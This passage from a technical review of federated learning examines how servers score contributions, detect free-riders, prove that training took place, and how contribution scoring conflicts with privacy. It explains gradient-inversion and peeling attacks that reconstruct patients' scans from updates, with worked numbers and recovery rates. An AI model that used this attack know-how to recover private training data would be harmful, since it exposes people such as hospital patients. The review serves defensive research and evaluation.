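1. It rescales all updates to the same length and adds them up, giving more weight to participants with better reputations.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each participant's update and the combined update.
3. It sets each new reputation to 95% of the old one plus 5% of the similarity.
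4. As in CFFL, it removes anyone whose reputation is below a third of an equal share and sends the others larger or smaller parts of the combined update.

In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest participants and two free-riders that sent random numbers, RFFL removed both free-riders within five rounds. Random numbers are easy to catch by similarity because, in a model with 199,210 parameters, a random update typically has a similarity of only about 0.002, positive or negative, to any given direction.

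#### A Shapley value without a validation set

Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, derived a similar score from the Shapley value. Their method, CGSV, values any subgroup by the cosine similarity between its combined update and the whole group's. The server can calculate this by adding up updates, without training any more models. It would still have to go through every possible subgroup to get the exact score, so the researchers approximate it with the similarity between each participant's own update and the group's.

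The error of this shortcut has a proven limit, but the proof assumes that no participant's update is nearly perpendicular to the combined one. It therefore doesn't cover some of the participants that are hardest to judge, such as a hospital whose data have little in common with the others'.

The scores followed data quality well in a test with five participants. Each had 600 images of digits, and three had some wrong labels.

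| Wrong labels | Average score | Share of the combined update withheld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 1% |
| None | 0.33 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.19 | 35% |
| 40% | 0.09 | 68% |
| 60% | 0.04 | 83% |

CGSV's extra computing took at most 0.4 times as long as the training itself, compared with up to 141 times for a method that calculated Shapley values from validation accuracy. When set to follow contributions most closely, CGSV had fairness scores from 84 to 100.

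#### Where comparing directions fails

A free-rider can score higher than every honest participant by resending the previous round's combined update. Suppose ten honest updates have the same length and each pair has a similarity of 0.25, because they share a common direction but also vary a lot individually. Each then has a similarity of 0.57 to their sum. If the common direction stays the same and the individual variation is new in each round, the previous round's sum has a similarity of 0.77 to the current one, because adding up the updates cancels much of the variation. Nakamura cites earlier work that found RFFL ineffective against this kind of fake update. CGSV scores participants in the same way, and Xu, Lyu and colleagues assumed that everyone was honest and left cheating to future research.

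A server that compares the directions of updates can also undervalue rare data. In the earlier example of ten hospitals, the updates from the nine with ordinary data each have a similarity of 0.99 to the average update. The tenth hospital, which has the only scans of a rare disease, has a similarity of 0.11. Its share of the total is about 1.2%, below RFFL's threshold of 3.3%, so RFFL would eventually remove it. Real updates overlap more, and unusual data do not always lead to exclusion. When participants had data for anywhere from one to all ten digits, they averaged 73% accuracy in RFFL, compared with 53% when training alone.

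Xu and Lyu found a more serious failure when they added saboteurs that had trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s. With five honest participants and two, five or ten saboteurs, almost all the runs they plotted ended with only saboteurs left in the group. In a run with ten honest participants and eleven saboteurs, the best honest participant still reached 93.5% accuracy. Xu and Lyu explain that honest participants escape harm in such cases because RFFL expels them and they then train alone. They add that these saboteurs are difficult to distinguish from honest participants with little or poor data.

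Even when every participant is honest, the scores take time to settle. In one CGSV test with three participants, the one with the most varied data received a low score at first, and its score reflected its contribution only after further rounds. Honest participants can also get negative scores because training is noisy. A server that waits for the scores to settle avoids some of these mistakes, but gives free-riders more time with the model.

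Tastan, Fares and colleagues argue that comparing whole updates works poorly for deep networks. Their method, ShapFed, compares only the last layer and calculates a separate similarity score for each category the model predicts. If the rare disease is one of ten categories, the tenth hospital could get a high score for that category and low scores for the rest. ShapFed then averages the scores over all categories, which would hide the hospital's value again. However, an operator could look at the separate scores before deciding whom to reward or expel.

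### Measuring what each participant adds

The server can also train models with and without a participant and compare them. Computing the Shapley value this way requires a model for every possible group of participants, which soon becomes impractical. If each model took an hour to train, the calculation would take six weeks for ten participants and 120 years for twenty.

A server can avoid retraining by saving the updates from each round, averaging them for every possible group of participants and testing the resulting models on a validation set. The number of tests still doubles with each additional participant, though random sampling can reduce it. Someone must also supply the validation set.

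Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, tested how stable these scores are. They ran more than 20,000 federated trainings on four image datasets, with three or five honest participants, and calculated Shapley values in every round. They kept the participants' data and the type of model fixed and changed only the rule the server used to combine updates, testing FedAvg and seven alternatives. With three participants, one participant's share of the total reward sometimes differed by as much as 50 percentage points between two rules. Between FedAvg and another rule, the difference could reach 30 points.

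Some aggregation rules reduce the influence of unusual updates, so under those rules a participant with unusual data really does contribute less to the resulting model. Geimer and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that contributions shouldn't depend on the server's choice of rule. But an operator still has trouble setting rewards, because participants can argue for whichever rule favours them.

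The researchers also compared the scores with each participant's share of the data. The table shows the average squared error, multiplied by 100, for FedAvg on the ten-category photographs, and the error expected from giving all three participants equal shares.

| Amounts of data | Measured shares | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Very uneven | 3.71 | 16.67 |
| Slightly uneven | 0.86 | 2.15 |
| Almost equal | 0.77 | 0.22 |

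Measuring contributions was much better than assuming they were equal when participants had very different amounts of data, but worse when they had almost the same amounts. The scores might therefore reflect mostly noise in the networks Kuo and colleagues described, which ask for roughly equal contributions. However, a participant's share of the data is only a rough standard for its contribution, because equal amounts of data can differ in quality.

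In *FedRandom*, the same researchers tried to make the scores more stable by averaging them over many training runs. In each round, the server picks one of five averaging rules at random, and it repeats the whole training 30 times. The scores varied less than a quarter as much between these runs as between the eight fixed rules. Some of this improvement comes from the design, since runs that mix the same five rules are likely to be similar.

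The scores came closer to the participants' shares of the data in nearly all settings, but usually not by much. On the photographs with very uneven data and two local passes, the average distance fell from 0.245 to 0.214. The paper's abstract reports a reduction of more than a third in half of the scenarios, but only three of the 36 averages in its results fell by that much. Three hospitals with a small model may be able to run thirty extra trainings, but for a large model, the measurement would take many times more computation than the training.

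### Proving that training took place

A participant could instead prove that it ran the agreed training program, most directly by letting an auditor repeat the work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a way to do this despite the small rounding differences between processors, which can make two honest runs end in different models. In a comparison on the image network VGG-11, the method was about 220 times more efficient per training step than a cryptographic proof. But the auditor needs the training data, which the hospitals joined federated learning to avoid sharing.

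Trusted hardware could keep the data hidden. The trusted execution environments that *Aequa* relies on can certify which program ran inside them. But participants need suitable processors and must trust the manufacturer.

A zero-knowledge proof requires neither special hardware nor an auditor with access to the data. The participant first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes its dataset without revealing it. After training, the participant proves that running the agreed program on that dataset and the model it received gives the submitted update. The server can check the proof quickly without learning anything else about the data.

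Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system for proving the training of deep networks. *zkDL* (2023) reports much faster proofs for a network of similar size. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by training only a small set of parameters added to an existing language model.

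| System | What it trains | Data per step | Proving time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Version of VGG-11 with 10.1 million parameters | 16 images | 882 seconds |
| *zkDL* | Eight-layer network with 10 million parameters | 64 examples | Under 1 second |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Small addition to a language model | 2,048 tokens | 17 seconds |

The types of network differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems, but it does show how much proving time depends on the network and the method. A hospital that makes five passes through 6,000 scans needs 1,875 steps with batches of 16. At Kaizen's speed, the proof for one round would take 19 days. With batches of 64 and *zkDL*'s speed, it would take less than eight minutes. Checking is fast in either case, and a server can verify a Kaizen proof in 0.13 seconds.

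#### Proofs about the finished model

Some newer systems prove a property of the finished model instead of proving every training step. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases the proof on how close the model is to the best one for the committed data. This approach doesn't fit federated averaging well, because participants return their models after a few passes over their data, usually long before they reach an optimum.

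Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider proofs of every step impractical for large language models. In their system, a trainer commits to a model before an auditor chooses test texts, so the trainer can't adapt the model to them. The trainer then proves how well the committed model predicts the texts, without revealing its parameters. By adding up measurements of the main operations, the researchers estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

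In federated learning, such a proof would work like a validation test that keeps the participant's model private. It would have the same weakness, because a free-rider could commit to an unchanged copy of the global model and truthfully prove that it performs well.

#### What a proof of training leaves open

A proof of every training step rules out copied or re-sent changes, but it doesn't show that the data were useful. C could fill a dataset with random images and labels, or with 5,000 copies of one scan, then commit to it, train on it as agreed and produce a valid proof.

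C would at least have to do the computing. That removes the advantage of free-riding for a participant like A, which has good data and free-rides only to avoid that work. For C, which has no data, the requirement could make matters worse for the group, because an honest update from random labels can pull the model toward wrong answers, while an unchanged copy only slows training.

Such an update is easier to catch, however, because it would probably do badly on a validation set. In the CGSV test, a participant with 60% wrong labels scored about an eighth as much as one with clean data. Proofs and quality checks therefore work better together. A participant would have to train to produce the proof and have reasonably good data to pass the quality check, although a hospital with rare data could still fail it.

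A commitment can also help an operator check where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* ties its proofs to records of the data's origin. If a medical registry had approved a list of genuine scans, a hospital could prove that its training set contained only scans from that list, without showing any of them. C could then no longer use invented images, but the registry would have to inspect the scans, and the proof would be only as reliable as that inspection.

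## What it costs in privacy to make contributions visible

If participants published every update, they could check one another for free-riding, but Lyu and colleagues reject this because it would weaken privacy. In some cases, a reader can use an update to reconstruct the scans or records it was computed from.

### How a gradient reveals its input

The simplest case is a single artificial neuron that receives two pixel brightnesses, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive:

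$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in $z$. Raising the bias by one raises $z$ by one, so the gradient for the bias is 0.5. Raising $w_1$ by one raises $z$ by $x_1$, so the gradient for that weight is 0.5 times $x_1$. If a participant reports gradients of 0.1 and 0.35 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias, anyone who sees them can divide the weight gradients by the bias gradient to recover the pixels, 0.2 and 0.7. The same division recovers a whole scan from the gradients of a neuron connected to all its pixels.

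Participants usually train on batches, which offers some protection. An image that doesn't activate the neuron adds nothing to the neuron's gradients, so if only one image in the batch activates it, the division still returns that image exactly. If two images activate it, the division returns a blend. Suppose the second image has pixels of 0.6 and 0.1 and a bias gradient of 0.3. Adding the two images' gradients gives 0.28 and 0.38 for the weights and 0.8 for the bias. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient then gives 0.35 and 0.475, which matches neither image.

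*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes a way to separate many such blends. If another neuron reacted only to the first image, the server can recover the image from that neuron. It then calculates the image's contribution to the blended neuron (0.1, 0.35 and 0.5) and subtracts it, leaving 0.18, 0.03 and 0.3. Dividing again gives the second image, 0.6 and 0.1. Each recovered image can help the server recover others. Calculating a contribution requires the image's label, so the server tries every possible label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. If no label does, the supposed image is a blend and the server discards it.

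The test used a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The table shows the percentage of each batch that a server recovered exactly by reading the gradients without tampering with the model.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.7 | 94.7 | 17.5 |
| Hundred-category photographs | 100 | 100 | 24.7 |
| Ten-category photographs | 99.4 | 66.6 | 21.5 |
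| Smartphone motion records | 100 | 47.5 | 11.5 |
| Handwritten digits | 48.4 | 1.7 | 0.2 |

The paper reports 94 to 100% recovery on image benchmarks at batch sizes up to 128, but only two of its seven image collections reach 94% at 128. A server that altered the biases before sending out the model did much better, recovering 98% of ImageNet batches of 300.

Unusual examples were the most exposed, because they activate neurons that the rest of the batch does not. In one batch of 256 images, the method recovered 61, most of them among the least typical. A hospital's scans of a rare disease may therefore be the easiest to reconstruct, and several contribution scores also undervalue its update.

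The attack requires the network's first layer to connect every input to every neuron, which is common in models for tabular data but not in modern image models. In the tests, the weights still had their random starting values, and each participant took a single training step. A hospital that makes five passes over 6,000 scans in batches of 50 takes 600 steps and sends only the combined update. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi leave that case to future work.

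### Reconstructing data by trial and error

Most attacks search for the data instead of solving for them. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this approach, called gradient inversion, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). The attacker starts with a random image $x$ and label $y$, computes the gradient they would produce, and compares it with the gradient the participant sent. It then adjusts the invented example, step by step, to shrink the difference:

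$$\min_{x,y}\; d\big(\nabla L(x,y),\, \nabla L(x^*,y^*)\big)$$

Here $x^*$ and $y^*$ are the real image and label, $L$ is the loss, and $d$ measures the distance between the two gradients. The attacker never sees $x^*$, but the search needs only the model and the real gradient, and the attacker has both. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) reports that the 2019 code worked on small, simple networks and that later attacks of this type still use essentially the same objective.

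An older attack doesn't require seeing anyone's individual update. In 2017, Hitaj, Ateniese and Pérez-Cruz showed that a participant could train a generative adversarial network (GAN), a system that learns to produce realistic artificial examples, while the shared model was still improving. Lyu and colleagues explain that the GAN produces typical examples of a category that only the victim holds. The attack requires that the attacker know the victim's labels and hold different categories, and that the victim lack effective privacy protection. It produces a typical face or digit rather than a copy of a particular record, but this could still expose someone if all the images in a category show the same person.

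The 2017 attack shows that hiding updates from other participants doesn't fully protect the data, because those participants still receive the global model in every round.

### What recent attacks recover

Attacks have since spread beyond single images. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, on text used to train language models, and on information that accumulates over several rounds. The last kind is particularly relevant to cross-silo training, because the server repeatedly sees updates from the same organisations.

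However, it is hard to reconstruct training photographs from the updates of large modern image models. Valadi and colleagues attacked five such models under conditions that favoured the attacker, with one full-size ImageNet photograph per update and a known label. They recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, and only noise when its update came from two photographs. From the other four they recovered vague colours at most. Attacks also failed on three models that locate objects in pictures when participants trained them in the normal way.

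Small details of a model's design made a large difference to what the attack recovered. In one comparison of two otherwise identical 18-layer networks, the attack recovered meaningful content from batches of 16 small photographs when the network rescaled its signals before each main operation, but nothing recognisable when the network rescaled them afterwards.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern, well-tuned image models, but they tested only one target per setting and excluded attackers who know what the data probably look like. Such knowledge can help a great deal. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) attacks vision transformers that participants adapt by training a small set of added parameters. It uses an image generator already trained on similar pictures, and presents reconstructions from batches of 4 and 16 images after a single training step.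 Attackers may not need to know the exact batch size. In *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, Bouros and Liavas (2026) found that a moderate overestimate generally preserved or improved the reconstruction.

Medical projects may be at greater risk than the ImageNet results suggest. Valadi and colleagues warn that medical imaging often uses small networks and low resolutions, like the set-ups they found vulnerable. Many hospital models use tables of patient records, and these models often begin with the type of layer that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi exploited.

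The possibility of an attack can be enough to stop a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the local models might contain sensitive information and that an attacker might be able to extract it. The providers did not extend the project, although nobody had shown that an attack on their model worked. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning where the parties assess the risks properly.

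### Who gets to see the updates

If all updates are public, every participant can verify the scores, but competitors can also try to reconstruct the training data behind them. A free-rider could also copy an honest participant's latest update, add a little noise and submit it in the next round.

In ordinary FedAvg, participants send their updates only to the server, which reduces the number of potential attackers to one. Nearly all the detection methods rely on this arrangement. Participants then have to trust the server not to attack them and to report the scores correctly. In very small groups, they may also be able to work out each other's updates. With two participants and known weights, each can recover the other's update by subtracting its own share from the combined update.

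A protected evaluator would compute the scores without letting anyone read the updates. It could be a program inside trusted hardware or a calculation on encrypted numbers. Participants would no longer have to trust the server's operator with their data, but they would have to trust the hardware or accept much more computation. They would also need some way to check the scores, since nobody could recompute them from the updates.

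### Secure aggregation

The server does not need individual updates to train the model, because averaging requires only their sum. Secure aggregation gives the server only that sum. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose that for one parameter, A's update is 0.20, B's is 0.10, and C, the free-rider in the three-party example, sends a fake update of 0. A and B agree on a mask of 5, A and C on −3, and B and C on 8. The first party in each pair adds the mask to its update, and the second subtracts it.

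| Participant | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | + 5 − 3 | 2.20 |
| B | 0.10 | − 5 + 8 | 3.10 |
| C | 0.00 | + 3 − 8 | −5.00 |
| Sum | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The server adds the three values it receives and gets 0.30, the correct total. Real systems draw the masks from a fixed range of whole numbers and let sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so a masked value reveals nothing about the update inside it. To form a weighted average, each participant multiplies its update by its declared amount of data before adding the masks.

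Homomorphic encryption is another way to do this. Rafi and colleagues explain that an additive scheme lets someone combine two encrypted numbers into an encrypted sum without learning either number. Whoever holds the secret key can then decrypt only the total.

Both methods protect C just as much as they protect A and B. A total of 0.30 could come from three honest updates of 0.10, from one honest update of 0.30 and two fakes, or from many other combinations. The server can't compare the directions of updates, test each one on a validation set or look for outliers. C has to follow the masking procedure, but this requires no data and almost no computing.

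C's fake update also weakens the other participants' privacy. If B suspects that C sent zeros, B can subtract its own 0.10 from the total to get A's update of 0.20. A expected its update to be combined with two other real ones, but there was only B's. The sum also reveals some information even with secure aggregation. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi note that secure aggregation does not by itself prevent attacks that test whether a particular record was in the training data, so operators usually combine it with added noise.

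### Scoring contributions without seeing them

The server can keep some accountability by scoring small groups. It could arrange nine participants in a three-by-three grid and learn only the sum of the updates in each row and column. If one row and one column score badly, the participant where they cross is the likely free-rider. The server still can't solve for any single update, because it has only six sums for nine unknown updates. But if there are two free-riders in different rows and columns, it gets four suspects, two of them innocent. Each sum also mixes only three updates instead of nine, which makes reconstruction easier. Recasens and colleagues report that methods based on group tests are usually less accurate than those that inspect updates individually.

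Participants could also evaluate themselves, since each one knows its own update and can subtract it from the total to see how the model would do without it. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) studies scores that work alongside secure aggregation. One of them meets all the paper's fairness conditions but relies on self-evaluation. This is a serious weakness because free-riders have every reason to report a high score.

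Another approach calculates a Shapley value on hidden numbers. *FLSSM* (2025) describes a method using arithmetic sharing, in which a participant splits each number into random parts and gives them to different computers. For instance, 0.20 could become 7.20 and −7.00. Neither part alone reveals anything, but the computers can add their parts separately and combine the results. This lets them assemble the model that each subgroup of participants would have produced and test it together. The method also shuffles and encrypts the test data to conceal who supplied them.

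Adding such shares takes little computation, but to multiply them the computers must exchange messages, and testing a neural network takes millions of multiplications for every subgroup. Recasens and colleagues consider schemes based on homomorphic encryption too slow for practical use, although they can match the accuracy of unencrypted ones. *FLSSM* similarly concludes that combining privacy with contribution scores that others can verify remains hard.

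### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides who sent what, while differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the numbers that are visible. A procedure $\mathcal{A}$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one record and any set of results $S$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_1)\in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D_2)\in S] + \delta$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. With $\epsilon = 1$, adding one patient's record can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. The small number $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions. Each further use of the data adds to the total $\epsilon$.

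To train a model with differential privacy, a participant computes the gradient for each example separately, scales down any that exceed a fixed length so that no single record has much influence, and adds random noise to the batch's combined gradient. Noise that participants add themselves protects them even from the server, while noise that the server adds after reading their updates protects them only from everyone else.

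Noise hides the differences that contribution scores depend on. Suppose ten honest updates share a common part of length 1, and each participant adds its own noise of length 3. Two honest updates then have a cosine similarity of 0.10. If the common direction has not changed, a free-rider that resends the previous round's average, which contains less noise, would have a similarity of 0.23 to an honest update.

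Averaging also reduces noise in the global model, and works best with many participants. With a thousand participants, the noise falls by a factor of about 32, compared with about 3 for ten participants. Lyu and colleagues note that one method for hiding whether a given user took part needs thousands of users to work acceptably, far more than the number of hospitals in a typical group.

Privacy conflicts most with detecting free-riders when the guarantee covers a whole participant rather than a single record, because the visible results must then look almost the same whether or not a hospital contributed. If $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, a test based on those results that clears 10% of non-contributors as contributors can clear at most 27% of honest participants. Protecting only single records leaves more room for detection, because a server can still recognise patterns formed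 by thousands of records.

### Tokens and noisy gradients

In July 2020, Lyu and colleagues proposed FDPDDL, a compromise between publishing everything and hiding everything. The system has no central server. Participants exchange noisy information directly and pay for it with digital tokens. The payments are recorded on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can alter alone.

Before training together, participants test each other on artificial data. Each trains a differentially private GAN on its own data and publishes some of the generated examples without labels. The others label these examples with the models they trained alone. The publisher treats the most common label for each example as correct and gives each participant a credibility score based on how often its labels match.

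Suppose a fourth participant, D, publishes 60 artificial digits. A agrees with the majority on 54 of them, B on 48 and C, which guesses, on 6. Dividing each count by the total of 108 gives credibilities of 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. The minimum credibility is two-thirds of an equal share, or 0.17 for a group of four, so D reports C. If most participants report C, the blockchain excludes it.

Participants then trade gradients:

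1. Each chooses a sharing level. With a model of 100,000 parameters and a level of 10%, it offers up to 10,000 gradient values at a time.
2. Its starting tokens are its sharing level times the number of parameters times the number of other participants, or 30,000 in a group of four.
3. It pays one token for each value it downloads and earns one for each value it supplies. It requests more from participants it finds more credible.
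4. Suppliers add noise to their gradients and send the largest values first.
5. The buyer tests the resulting model on data it has held back, with and without each supplier's gradients, and updates its credibility scores.

The last step uses the formula

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-15(x-0.5)}}, \qquad x = \frac{acc}{acc+acc_j}$$

where $acc$ is the accuracy with supplier $j$'s gradients and $acc_j$ is the accuracy without them. The buyer averages the result with the supplier's previous credibility.

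In simulations with up to 50 participants, fairness, measured as the correlation between contributions and final accuracy, ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, compared with −0.97 to 0.38 for an ordinary system without privacy protection. It declined as groups grew, from at least 0.85 with four participants to at most 0.78 with fifty. The table compares the highest accuracy, in per cent, that any participant reached when everyone had the same amount of data and the same sharing level.

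| Task and participants | Alone | FDPDDL | Ordinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 4 | 87.4 | 88.4 | 91.7 |
| Handwritten digits, 50 | 88.8 | 95.3 | 97.4 |
| House numbers, 4 | 57.9 | 67.7 | 78.3 |
| House numbers, 50 | 59.2 | 84.5 | 89.2 |
| Hospital readmissions, 4 | 53.5 | 63.2 | 65.6 |
| Hospital readmissions, 50 | 54.0 | 74.6 | 77.1 |

Everyone benefited from taking part, but privacy and fairness greatly reduced the benefit for small groups. On the digit data, four participants obtained about a quarter of the possible gain.

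The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The total budget is $\epsilon = 6$, which allows one record to make a result about 400 times as likely. To make training with noise work, Lyu and colleagues enlarged each participant's data a hundredfold, and for tabular data they did this by repeating each record 100 times. They counted the copies as separate examples, so the stated budget appears to cover only one copy of a patient's record. For all 100 copies together, the general rule for groups of records gives a bound on $\epsilon$ that is 100 times as large, which provides no meaningful protection.

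Lyu and colleagues report that no free-rider survived both stages and that the labelling test caught most of them. The second stage looks much weaker in theory. If C stays in and sends only zeros, removing the zeros changes nothing, so $x$ is 0.5 and C scores 0.5. A supplier whose gradients raise accuracy from 88% to 90% scores only 0.52. If A and B are both suppliers of this kind, C's credibility with D rises from 0.06 to 0.22 after one round, which is above the minimum.

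A free-rider with no data of its own could also pass the labelling test by labelling the examples by hand. Lyu and colleagues thought this too expensive for complex tasks, but a general-purpose image model could now label the examples cheaply.

The test can also exclude honest participants. In a simulation of the 2017 GAN attack, the victims held the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker held 5 to 9. The system usually expelled the attacker at the start because the attacker mislabelled the victims' examples. An honest participant that held only 5 to 9 would have failed the test for the same reason. Lyu and colleagues accept this, arguing that the others would gain little from such a participant.

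### Using privacy attacks to detect free-riders

The traces that data leave in an update also show that training took place. Recasens and colleagues used this in FRIDA (October 2024), a set of four tests that use privacy attacks to detect free-riders.

Two of the tests use canaries, which are labelled examples that the server sends to all participants in each round to train on alongside their own data. One test measures each returned model's loss on the canaries, which should be lower if the participant trained on them. The other compares the direction of the participant's update with the gradients of individual examples. In large networks, gradients for different examples are nearly perpendicular, so an honest participant's update should point slightly towards the canaries' gradients but not towards those of similar examples the server withheld.

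The other two tests use the gradients of the model's last layer to estimate how many examples of each category a participant has. A consistency test checks how much this estimated mix changes between rounds, because an honest participant's data stay the same. A diversity test checks whether the mix is just a blend of the group's average and equal amounts of each category, as one would expect from a recycled update with added noise.

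In a trial with eight participants, one was a free-rider using the best-disguised fake. On the ten-category photographs, the four tests had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.94 when participants had similar data, but only between 0.20 and 0.66 when their data was very different. In a larger trial with 100 participants and 10, 20 or 40 free-riders, the canary-direction test always scored at least 0.90. This test is applied to each participant separately, so it doesn't need an honest majority. But a free-rider with some computing power can defeat it by training on the canaries alone.

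Recasens and colleagues also tested FRIDA when honest participants protected their records with differential privacy, at privacy budgets of 9, 4 and 2. The table gives the range of F1 scores over the three budgets, again with one free-rider among eight.

| Fake update | Canary loss | Canary direction | Consistency | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received model plus noise | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.97–0.98 |
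| Last change resent with noise | 0.18–0.23 | 0.22–0.25 | 0.60–0.62 | 0.16–0.39 |
| Last change, rescaled to look honest | 0.14–0.21 | 0.20–0.25 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.88–0.90 |

Accusing all eight participants every time would score 0.22, so the canary tests had become useless. The category tests did better because the mix of categories depends on the whole dataset, and the noise hides only individual records. Recasens and colleagues call these tests robust, but the diversity test often failed against the resent change. Only honest participants added the privacy noise, so some fakes may have been easier to recognise than if free-riders had imitated it.

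FRIDA clears honest participants of free-riding by revealing information about their data. If the data is labelled by diagnosis, the server learns roughly how common each disease is among a hospital's patients, which the hospital may consider confidential.

FRIDA also requires the server to access each participant's update, so it doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation. Recasens and colleagues suggest two servers, one that holds the participants' identities and one that inspects the updates without a record of who sent them. This would hide the hospital's name but not the contents of its update, and in a small group the mix of diagnoses might be enough to identify the hospital.

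### Rewards behind a pass mark

A system can also let the server score the updates but hide the scores from everyone else. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of paying participants in tokens through a blockchain. In the public version, everyone can see the scores, and payments are proportional to them. In the private version, a participant submits a zero-knowledge proof that its score is at least 50 out of 100, without revealing the score, and all who pass receive equal payments.

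Thirty participants trained a network with about 44,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, with ten training in each of 20 rounds. Two participants sent zeros, two sent random noise and one repeated updates from five rounds earlier. A participant's score was 100 times the cosine similarity between its update and the average update, with negative values counted as zero.

This score has a flaw, because each update is part of the average it is compared with. If $\delta_i$ is one of $K$ updates and $\bar\delta$ is their average, then $\bar\delta$ contains $\delta_i/K$. Random noise is almost perpendicular to the other updates, so the only overlap is with its own share:

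$$\cos(\delta_i,\bar\delta) \approx \frac{\tfrac1K\|\delta_i\|^2}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|\bar\delta\|} = \frac{\|\delta_i\|}{K\,\|\bar\delta\|}$$

The noise had a length of about 2.1 in every round, while the average update became shorter as the model improved. When the average's length reached 0.42, the noise had a similarity of 2.1 / (10 × 0.42) = 0.5, exactly the pass mark. Measurements from one run closely matched the formula:

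| Round | Length of the average update | Predicted similarity | Measured similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.121 | 0.117 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.491 | 0.496 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.506 | 0.513 |
| 18 | 0.31 | 0.682 | 0.681 |

Sendros and colleagues write that noise crossed the pass mark in round 10, but in their measurements it was just below the mark in that round and above it in round 12.

Honest participants' scores moved the other way, averaging 72 in the first five rounds and 28 in the last five, while scores for noise rose from 6 to 49. Late in training, honest updates have little in common and mostly reflect the differences between participants' data. Ten perpendicular updates of equal length would each score 32, so the late honest updates scored no better than unrelated ones. In the last four rounds of this run, only senders of noise passed, and they received all the tokens. In round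 14 nobody passed, and the payment failed.

The five free-riders and other adversaries made up 16.7% of the participants. Over three runs, they received an average of 24.5% of the tokens in the private version and 10.3% in the version with public scores. Their share also varied much more in the private version, from 15.1% to 31.6%, compared with 9.3% to 10.9% in the public one. Payments among honest participants were also more unequal in the private version.

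The private version hid the scores and also replaced proportional payments with equal ones. Suppose 20 honest participants score 75 each and ten fake identities score 50 each. The fakes receive 25% of the tokens with proportional payments and 33% with equal payments, whether or not anyone can see the scores. But the two changes are hard to separate in practice, because proportional payments on a public blockchain would reveal the scores.

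The experiment had only three runs, one simple task and a short training period, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. Sendros and colleagues also replaced the program that checks the proofs with a stand-in that followed the same workflow but did no cryptographic checking. As designed, the proof isn't tied to the score the coordinator calculated, so a participant could prove a claim about a score it had invented. The researchers suggest having the coordinator sign each score to prevent this.

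Despite its name, the private version hides only the scores, and only from the public and the other participants. The coordinator still reads every update, so it could attempt gradient inversion just as an ordinary server could.

The coordinator could correct the flaw in the score by comparing each update with the average of the others. Noise would then score close to zero at every stage. Sendros and colleagues mention this remedy but note that it would complicate the zero-knowledge proofs. The remedy would not stop a free-rider that resends a recent combined update.

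## Do rewards and penalties make participants contribute more?

Scoring contributions and catching free-riders help a group only if participants respond by contributing more. Most research on how they would respond uses game theory to calculate what a purely self-interested organisation would do.

### A game with ten organisations

Suppose ten organisations can each contribute data to a shared model. An organisation loses 3 units of value by contributing, and each contribution gives 1 unit to every organisation in the group, including the one that made it. Contributing therefore leaves an organisation 2 units worse off, whatever the other nine do. So nobody contributes and everyone gets zero, although each would gain 7 units if all ten contributed.

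The group can change the choice by treating non-contributors differently. The table shows what one organisation gains under four rules.

| What non-contributors get | Contributes, as do nine others | Does not, but nine others do | Contributes alone | Nobody contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 7 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| No model | 7 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| A model worth half as much | 7 | 4.5 | −2 | 0 |
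| The same model and a bill of 2.5 | 7 | 6.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

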